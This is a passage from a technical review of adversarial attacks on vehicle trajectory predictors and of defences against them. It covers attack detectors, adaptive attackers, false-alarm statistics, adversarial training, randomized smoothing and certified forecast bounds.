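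The 2026 method reached a ROC AUC of 0.93 on highway data, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on Apolloscape, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the 2025 method. At the threshold that caught 95% of abnormal cases, the 2026 method also flagged 24%, 31% and 39% of normal cases on the same three datasets. These false alarm rates are too high for a detector that triggers braking.

The method's guarantee of a short delay holds only if the abnormal difference is larger than $\zeta$. An informed attacker can try to keep the difference just below $\zeta$, at 0.19 in the example, so that $W_k$ never grows. Staying below $\zeta$ limits the attacker to errors like those in normal traffic, which is a benefit, but normal errors in a busy city can already be large.

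The greater weakness of error monitoring is delay, because a vehicle must wait three seconds to fully score a three-second forecast, and by then it may already have braked for the false cut-in. Error monitoring therefore works better against repeated attacks than single ones. A detector that examines the path can raise an alarm before the planner uses the forecast, so the two approaches could work together.

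### What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Neither of the 2023 detectors was tested against an attacker trying to evade it. A more recent detector by Fan, Wang and Li is also designed to detect adversarial paths without labelled attacks. Schumann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this detector could keep an automated vehicle from being misled, but that other defences remained largely unexplored.

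*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tests what an informed attacker can change in a related field, forecasting traffic from a network of road sensors. The attacker falsifies speed readings along a stretch of road. The defence, VetTraffic, compares a sensor's reading with an estimate based on neighbouring sensors, much as a vehicle could compare a car's motion with the surrounding traffic.

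On one combination of model and dataset, VetTraffic had an error of 11.9 against the ordinary attack and 13.6 when the attacker also minimised the detector's suspicion score. The paper describes this as a small gain for the attacker because the error stayed below the 14.2 of the strongest baseline, a model trained on the ordinary attack. However, VetTraffic's lead over that baseline shrank by almost three quarters, from 2.3 to 0.6. The result is not direct evidence about vehicle paths, but it is a good reason to measure a detector's value only after the attacker has adapted.

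### Choosing attacks for a fair test

A fair test uses altered paths that a car could drive and that leave the original manoeuvre possible. Otherwise the detector may be credited with finding attacks that could never occur. The normal paths should go through the same reconstruction and smoothing as the altered ones, so that the detector cannot identify attacks by differences in processing.

The test should also include attack methods that the detector's developers did not use in training. *Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks* (Ying, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used two known and six unknown attacks. For in-lane perturbations, several published methods produce paths in very different ways. For example, *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Fan, Wang and Li, 2024) trains a generator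 of misleading paths against a discriminator that tries to distinguish them from real driving, then fits the result to a vehicle model. Because the discriminator is a kind of detector, the generator is already trained, to some extent, to evade detection.

| Attack method | How it creates the path | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Control search (Schumann and colleagues) | Alters acceleration and curvature, with limits on the future path | The detector relies on impossible motion |
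| SA-Attack (Yin and colleagues) | Drives smooth arcs along a misleading reference path | It relies on sudden steering or a poor join with the future path |
| DTP-Attack (Li and colleagues) | Shrinks a random perturbation using yes-or-no answers | It relies on traces of a gradient search |
| Generative attack (Fan and colleagues) | Imitates the statistics of real driving | It relies on unusual average motion |

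The tester can train the detector on three of these methods, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each has been left out once. The worst of the four results is more useful than their average, since an attacker can choose the method.

### Including the detector in the search

Unfamiliar attacks still do not try to evade the particular detector under test. For that, the search needs the detector's score $S$ and its alarm threshold $b$. The tester can add a penalty to the usual objective:

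$$\max_{\delta\in C}\; L\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;S(X+\delta)-b\bigr).$$

A path below the threshold incurs no penalty. If the best path still raises an alarm, the tester increases $\lambda$ and searches again. The final result is the largest forecast error among the paths that raise no alarm, which estimates the worst unflagged error from the previous section.

The contrastive detector would allow such a search because its feature extractor and encoder are neural networks, so gradients can pass from the score back to the car's positions or controls. If the final classifier outputs only yes or no, the tester can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, then check the finished path with the original classifier.

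A failed search may only mean that the search was weak. With $\lambda=0$, the search should find errors as large as an ordinary attack does. A larger displacement bound should never reduce the worst error, because every path under the smaller bound is still available. The search should also find an error at least as large as that of any undetected path from the four methods in the table. If one of these checks fails, the tester should try more starting points, more rounds or a black-box search before concluding that the detector stopped the attack.

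The test should also account for the attacker's choice of location, because a detector that does well on average can still miss almost any sway at a particular junction. The tester should report results separately for straight roads, bends, junctions and slow traffic, and run the planner on the worst paths that the detector fails to flag. If the vehicle changes its driving after an alarm, the tester should also search for perturbations that trigger false alarms.

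### False alarms per hour of driving

Testers should measure the false alarm rate on long, continuous recordings of ordinary driving, because short clips cannot show how often alarms occur or whether they cluster in certain traffic. Guo and Su use the mean time to false alarm, which is the average time a detector runs in normal conditions before it raises a false alarm. A mean of ten hours corresponds to 0.1 false alarms an hour.

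The tester should fix the alarm threshold on one set of recordings and count false alarms on another. The tester must then use the same threshold when searching for attacks that the detector doesn't flag. Otherwise a developer could report few false alarms at a loose threshold and few missed attacks at a strict one.

A recording with no false alarms must be long to show that the false alarm rate is low. If false alarms occur independently at a rate $r$ per hour, the chance of none in $H$ hours is $e^{-rH}$, which falls to 5% when $rH$ is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours, the tester therefore needs about 300 hours without a false alarm.

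### How many scenarios are enough

The same reasoning applies to missed attacks. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero misses in 100 scenarios is therefore consistent with a miss rate as high as about 3%. One miss in 100 raises that limit to 4.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

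Scenarios from the same place are not independent, because they share a road layout and often similar traffic. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenarios, 50 from each of 20 junctions, and the results within a junction have a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of independent scenarios is

$$\frac{1000}{1+(50-1)\times0.2}\approx93 ,$$

so even a perfect result allows a miss rate of about 3%. Adding junctions would improve the test much more than cutting further clips from the same 20.

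For an informed attacker, a miss is a scenario where the search found a path that misled the predictor without raising an alarm. The calculation accounts only for chance in the tester's choice of scenarios, not for the possibility that a better search might find such a path in many of the 100 scenarios where the first search found none.

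## Predictors and planners that tolerate small perturbations

Any detector will miss some altered paths, so a developer can also try to make predictors and planners less sensitive to small changes in a path. This defence doesn't depend on detecting an attack, but it usually changes every forecast, and nearly all forecasts are for ordinary drivers. A tester therefore has to measure forecast error both under attack and in normal driving.

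Suppose a defence lowers the attacked error by $b$ and raises the normal error by $c$. If a share $p$ of all paths is adversarial, the average error falls only if

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

This break-even share is a quick way to compare the drawbacks of different defences, but it is crude, because an error aimed at the automated vehicle's path can do more harm than an ordinary error of the same size.

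### Smoothing and random augmentation

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple defences in 2022. Augmentation adds random perturbations, within the vehicle's limits, to some of the training paths. Trajectory smoothing replaces each position with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker in these tests knew the defence, and the gradient search included the smoothing step.

| Measure | Error under attack | Error in normal driving |
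|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing in training, smoothing in use | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only flagged paths, in use only | −12% | +6% |

Smoothing paths only in use, and not in training, does so much harm because the predictor then receives paths unlike those it was trained on. Smoothing only flagged paths avoids most of the harm. The variance rule flags 27% of normal paths, so the 28% increase should fall to about 8%, which is close to the measured 6%. But an attacker who stays below the rule's threshold also avoids the smoothing.

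Smoothing removes little of the attack. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, it turns a path that alternates between 0.2 m left and 0.2 m right into a straight line, but it leaves a steady sideways drift unchanged, and a drift can also mislead a predictor. The latest position, which many predictors depend on most, is also hard to smooth because it has no later neighbour to average with.

The benefit varied between models. Augmentation alone cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. Smoothing worked better for FQA, which relies on the last two positions.

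### Maps and the choice of predictor

An in-lane perturbation does not change the map, so a predictor that uses the map should depend less on the altered positions. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a map reduced the ADE of Trajectron++ by 22% without an attack and by 31% with one, but the errors they list give reductions of 49% (from 5.31 to 2.69 m) and 22% (from 8.73 to 6.81 m). The reported 31% matches the fall in FDE under attack. By the listed errors, the attack increased ADE by 4.1 m with the map and 3.4 m without it.

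In the AdvDO tests, Cao and colleagues found that average displacement error (ADE) under attack was about 11% lower with a map for both AgentFormer and Trajectron++. ADE without an attack fell by a similar proportion. A map is worth having because it improves forecasts in general, but these results don't show that it gives much specific protection against attacks.

The choice of predictor can matter more. In the *STEP* roundabout tests with a 1 m bound, ADAPT's error rose by 34%, from 1.74 to 2.32 m. Wayformer was the most accurate of the attacked models in normal driving, with an error of 1.36 m, but its error rose to 10.31 m under attack. AutoBot's rose from 1.65 to 14.49 m. Each figure is the error for the best of six forecasts.

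The size of the perturbation hardly affected the two weaker models. AutoBot's error was already 14.48 m with a 0.25 m bound, and it was almost the same when the search targeted ADAPT or Wayformer instead. This suggests that the errors came partly from something all the altered paths shared, perhaps the reconstruction from acceleration and curvature. Running the reconstruction with no perturbation would show whether it contributes to the error.

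Training on the larger and more varied Argoverse 2 dataset also seemed to help. With this training, Wayformer's error rose from 3.21 to about 8.5 m, a smaller increase but from a much higher starting error. However, the search had targeted the versions trained only on roundabouts, so the other versions were tested only on paths transferred from those.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training runs the attack during training. For each example, a search finds a perturbation that misleads the current model, and the training step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the resulting error:

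$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(X,Y)}\ \max_{\delta\in C}\ L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr).$$

Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it is resource-intensive and a model trained against one attack goal may remain weak against another. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the plain version also makes normal forecasts much worse.

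A trajectory predictor can learn to disregard a car's history if that history is too unreliable during training. An example with handwritten digits illustrates this. A model had to complete a digit from its top left quarter. When training added adversarial noise to that quarter, the model learned to ignore the quarter and drew the same digit for every input.

Many predictors draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, which makes the gradient noisy, so RobustTraj uses the most likely value instead when it searches for perturbations during training. It also adds a penalty that keeps the model's internal representation of a path similar before and after the perturbation. The model also trains on unaltered paths and on additional drivable paths generated with a bicycle model.

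The table gives the results for AgentFormer on nuScenes when the search could move each coordinate by up to 0.5 m. The errors are for the best of five forecasts, and the break-even shares are calculated from them.

| Defence | Normal ADE (m) | Attacked ADE (m) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | – |
| Random augmentation | 2.10 | 4.35 | 24% |
| Smoothing in training and use | 2.11 | 4.19 | 22% |
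| Both of the above | 2.17 | 4.14 | 25% |
| Smoothing in use only | 2.40 | 4.43 | 45% |
| Smoothing flagged paths | 2.08 | 4.45 | 26% |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 34% |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2% |

The simple measures did about as well here as in 2022, which makes both sets of results more credible. RobustTraj is far better than any of them. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, RobustTraj's improved search alone lowered attacked ADE from 6.86 to 3.88 m but raised normal ADE from 2.05 to 2.61 m. Its other three changes brought normal ADE back down to 2.14 m and attacked ADE down slightly further, to 3.69 m.

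Cao, Xu and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner that replans as it drives. Attacks caused 10 collisions when AgentFormer was trained ordinarily and none when it was trained with RobustTraj. The main results don't report collisions without attacks, so they don't show whether the defence made the planner more cautious or less safe in normal driving.

### Why the training attacks should be drivable

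Cao and colleagues trained two versions of AgentFormer, one on paths from the 2022 search, some of which no car could drive, and one on their own drivable paths. They then measured each version's miss rate, the share of forecasts too far from the true path to count as correct.

| Training | Normal driving | 2022 search | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.2% | 34.3% | 44.0% |
| On paths from the 2022 search | 37.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
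| On AdvDO paths | 35.1% | 36.8% | 36.4% |

Training on the 2022 paths made the model worse in normal driving, worse against the search used in its training, and only slightly better against AdvDO. Cao and colleagues suggest that the training failed because the paths were unrealistic. When a path turns almost on the spot and the car then drives straight on, the model learns a relationship that never occurs on a road.

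The AdvDO paths removed 54% of the ADE that the attack had added. They lowered the miss rate under attack by 7.6 percentage points but raised it in normal driving by 6.9 points. Nearly half of all paths would have to be adversarial for the average miss rate to fall.

Drivable paths are more clearly useful as ordinary training data. Cao and colleagues generated paths that deviated in a random direction instead of towards the largest error. Adding these to the training set reduced AgentFormer's normal ADE from 1.83 to 1.69 m, whereas random augmentation without a vehicle model had raised normal ADE in the RobustTraj comparison. The AdvDO paths also looked plausible to five licensed drivers, who viewed 50 of them on a map and judged about two, on average, to break traffic rules. The drivers saw no unaltered paths for comparison.

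RobustTraj complicates the argument, because its training search moved positions with no vehicle limits, yet its error on unperturbed data rose by only 3%. Unrealistic attacks may therefore harm a model mainly when they make up most of its training data. RobustTraj's published tests also had no vehicle limits, so it remains uncertain how well it would resist a search confined to drivable paths.

### Training on the driver's intention

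*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds the driver's intention to adversarial training. Like the reconstruction detector described earlier, its predictor compresses a scene into a few numbers, including time headway and the driver's intended sideways movement. If an attack makes the model infer the wrong direction, training gives more weight to correcting it. The model should then get the manoeuvre right before it refines the exact path.

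The table gives ADE in metres, first in normal driving and then under an attack that maximises ADE. The last row gives results for training on a mix of normal and attacked scenes.

| Training | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | Apolloscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.43 / 5.17 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.78 / 3.93 |
| Standard adversarial | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.87 / 3.68 |
| Semantics-guided | 1.75 / 3.51 | 1.20 / 2.67 | 1.87 / 2.90 |
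| Semantics-guided, mixed | 1.64 / 3.73 | 1.07 / 3.33 | 1.86 / 3.17 |

The semantics-guided method had the lowest error under attack on all three datasets, but it made normal forecasts 52% worse on Argoverse 2. Mixing in normal scenes reversed about a third of that decline but also removed about a third of the protection against attacks.

The method also transferred better between attack goals. When trained only against sideways attacks, it had a forward error of 2.52 m under a lengthwise attack, compared with 3.01 m for standard adversarial training. A version without the intention labels reached 2.54 m, so most of the gain probably came from compressing the scene.

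That compression may also make the method look more robust than it is. Jiao and colleagues mention that it filters out rapid fluctuations, and an attack that moves positions by up to 1 m at ten samples a second can easily produce jagged paths. The filter would be less useful against a smooth, drivable drift. But the method reduced sideways error most on Apolloscape, by 73%, where paths sampled only twice a second can contain much less jitter. A test with drivable paths would show how much of the benefit comes from filtering out jitter.

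### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing leaves the recorded path as it is and averages the forecasts. The vehicle makes several copies of the other car's path, adds different random noise to each, and averages what the predictor $f$ returns:

$$g(X)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[f(X+\varepsilon)\bigr]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

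In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested this with $N=20$ and noise levels $\sigma$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m.

Averaging helps only where the predictor reacts abruptly. Suppose a predictor forecasts a full lane change of 3.7 m once a car is more than 0.3 m off centre, and no change below that. Moving the car from 0.25 to 0.35 m shifts the forecast by 3.7 m. With noise of $\sigma=0.25$ m, 42% of the noisy copies exceed the threshold before the move and 58% after it, so the average forecast shifts by only 0.6 m. But before the attack, the average forecast was already 1.6 m off, while the original forecast had no error.

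Averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input does not protect the crude predictor that extends a line through the last two positions. The predictor's response is linear, so the noise cancels out over many copies, and a 0.2 m shift of the last position still moves the three-second forecast by 1.4 m. With only 20 copies, the noise does not cancel completely and adds a random error of about half a metre to the forecast.

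Schumann and colleagues compared two places to add the noise. Noise on the positions makes each copy jagged, which can confuse a predictor that has only seen smooth driving. Noise on acceleration and curvature passes through a vehicle model first, so the copies look more like something a car could do. To make the two comparable, they chose the acceleration noise so that the resulting position noise is about $\sigma$ after $H$ steps:

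$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}.$$

For 12 positions at ten samples a second and $\sigma=0.25$ m, this gives about 1 m/s². The position noise builds up along the path, so it is largest at the latest position.

The next table gives results at the lowest noise level and a displacement bound of 0.25 m. "In use" means the predictor itself was not retrained.

| Predictor and data | Smoothing | Normal ADE (m) | Attacked ADE (m) |
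|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | None | 0.473 | 0.663 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | Positions, in use | 0.471 | 0.637 |
| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.169 | 1.867 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Controls, in use | 1.164 | 1.509 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions, in use | 0.341 | 1.405 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Controls, in training and use | 0.376 | 0.487 |
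| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.537 | 0.655 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Controls, in use | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Positions, in use | 1.504 | 1.582 |

Trajectron++ benefited the most by far on roundabouts, where smoothing the controls with noise in both training and use cut its error under attack by 90%. Without retraining, the same noise left an error of 2.82 m. Most of the improvement therefore came with retraining on noisy but drivable paths, which is a form of data augmentation.

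Part of this gain may have little to do with attacks. With no defence, a 0.25 m bound already increased Trajectron++'s error by 78% as much as a 1 m bound did. As with AutoBot, the predictor may be reacting to the path's reconstruction as well as its displacement. Training with noise on the controls exposes the predictor to reconstructed paths, so it would remove that sensitivity.

### What smoothing costs in normal driving

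The abstract says the benefit comes "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings". This is true of ADAPT with noise on its controls, and of Trajectron++ on left turns, where smoothing barely helped. On roundabouts, however, the most effective setting more than tripled Trajectron++'s error without an attack, from 0.116 to 0.376 m, and every other setting at least doubled it. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their discussion.

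A developer might reasonably accept an extra 26 cm, since it is small beside the 4.5 m saved under attack and the break-even share is about 5%. But the method had a clear drawback in the same case where it helped most, so it is misleading to say the benefit came without one.

The noise setting also has to suit the predictor. On roundabouts, adding noise to the positions nearly tripled ADAPT's error without an attack, to 1.504 m, which is more than twice its error under attack with no defence. For Trajectron++ without retraining, 1 m of control noise raised the error under attack from 4.99 to 10.60 m.

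### Which predictor the attack targeted

An attacker who knew about the smoothing would search for a path that misleads the smoothed predictor, averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of each candidate path. Schumann and colleagues do not say whether their search did this or targeted the unsmoothed predictor.

Their results suggest that the attack targeted the original predictor rather than the smoothed one. A larger displacement bound should never make the worst path less harmful, yet smoothed ADAPT's error on left turns was 1.51 m with a 0.25 m bound and 1.43 m with a 1 m bound. With 1 m of noise on the positions, the attack even lowered ADAPT's error, from 6.58 m in normal driving to 5.72 m. A search aimed at the smoothed predictor could have caused a larger error by leaving the path unchanged.

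A weak search could produce the same pattern, because random noise makes gradients unreliable. In either case, an informed attacker could probably cause larger errors than the table shows under attack. Repeating the search on the smoothed predictor would take roughly 20 times as much computation per step, which is feasible on recorded data.

### Guaranteed limits on the forecast

Smoothing can also provide a limit that holds against any attack up to a certain size, however good the search. So far, researchers have mainly demonstrated this for pedestrians. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, take the median of the noisy forecasts instead of the mean. If an attack changes the observed path by at most $R$ in total, each coordinate of the median forecast stays between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts:

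$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ g(X+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $R=0.1$ m and $\sigma=0.2$ m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. In practice the percentiles come from 100 noisy copies, so the limits are estimates. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

Accuracy under normal conditions fell only slightly. The final displacement error (FDE) of EqMotion, the most accurate of three predictors, rose from 1.12 to 1.14 m. The limits allowed an FDE of at most 2.07 m. Filtering out some of the noise before the forecast tightened the limits by about a third at the same accuracy.

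The guarantee covers only very small attacks, because $R$ applies to the whole path. An $R$ of 0.1 m, spread evenly over nine observed positions, allows a shift of 3.3 cm at each. An in-lane perturbation of 0.25 m at every position would need $R=0.75$ m, which would make the limits far wider.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify larger changes by asking a simpler question, which is whether the forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true path. If at least a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts does so, then more than half still will after any change smaller than

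$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In one pedestrian scene, this gave Trajectron++ a radius of 0.73 m, or about 0.26 m at each of eight positions, with all its possible forecasts included. However, the permitted average error was 2 m, which is more than half a lane width, and AgentFormer could not meet that limit. The effect on normal accuracy also varied by predictor. At the highest noise level, Trajectron++'s error fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 m, while that of another predictor, MemoNet, rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m.

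The *TrajRS* calculation requires the true future, so testers can run it on recordings but vehicles cannot run it while driving. The limits from Bahari and colleagues do not require the true future when the predictor returns a single path, so a planner could in principle avoid the whole area between them.

### Planning for more than one forecast

A planner can also reduce the harm by not relying on any single forecast. The contingency planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested chooses one immediate action $u_0$ that suits several possible futures, and a separate continuation $u_k$ for each:

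$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,c(u_0,u_k;\hat Y_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of future $\hat Y_k$ and $c$ is the planning cost. If the forecasts include both "cuts in" and "keeps lane", the vehicle can slow slightly and wait for the next forecast. This planner crashed less often than one that used a single forecast, but Bouzidi and colleagues did not test it under attack.

Several futures from one predictor are not independent, and an attack can distort them all. Under attack, the best of AgentFormer's five forecasts had an error of 5.09 m, and the best of AutoBot's six had an error of 14 m. A developer could add a future that does not come from the network, such as the car following its lane on the map, and give it a minimum probability.

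A planner can use reachable sets instead of forecasts. A car's reachable set contains every position it could reach within its physical limits. An in-lane perturbation of 20 cm hardly changes this set, because the car could move much farther in the next few seconds. But the set soon covers the whole road. A car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² can cross the 2 m between two cars in adjacent lanes in one second. An automated vehicle that avoided the full set could never drive alongside another car, so planners have to assume that other drivers mostly follow the rules.

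The certified limits for pedestrians give some idea of how much more cautious a planner would have to be to allow for them. In 49 to 57% of the scenes that Bahari and colleagues tested, at least one neighbouring pedestrian was inside the limits, although the forecasts led to a collision in only 9 to 11%. A planner that kept clear of the whole region would have to give way about five times as often. Road traffic is less crowded, but attacks on it can be larger. Too much caution is also dangerous, and Schumann and colleagues point out that early automated vehicles were often so hesitant that other drivers ran into them from behind.

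Limiting how hard the vehicle brakes for uncertain threats may be a more practical compromise. Suppose the vehicle brakes at no more than 3 m/s² for a predicted cut-in, and harder only once the other car has reached the lane line. A perturbed vehicle that stays in its lane then cannot cause an emergency stop. In the earlier example of two cars at 15 m/s, the driver behind needs a gap of about 7 m, compared with 27 m when the automated vehicle brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s².

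The limit delays the response to real cut-ins. At the average sideways speed of a five-second lane change, a car that starts in the centre of its lane takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the line. The limit raises the gap needed to avoid a collision from 1.6 to 4.1 m if that car is 5 m/s slower than the automated vehicle, and from 6.3 to 13 m if it is 10 m/s slower. The limit should therefore depend on the closing speed, and a tester should run real cut-ins alongside the false ones to measure how much the limit reduces safety.
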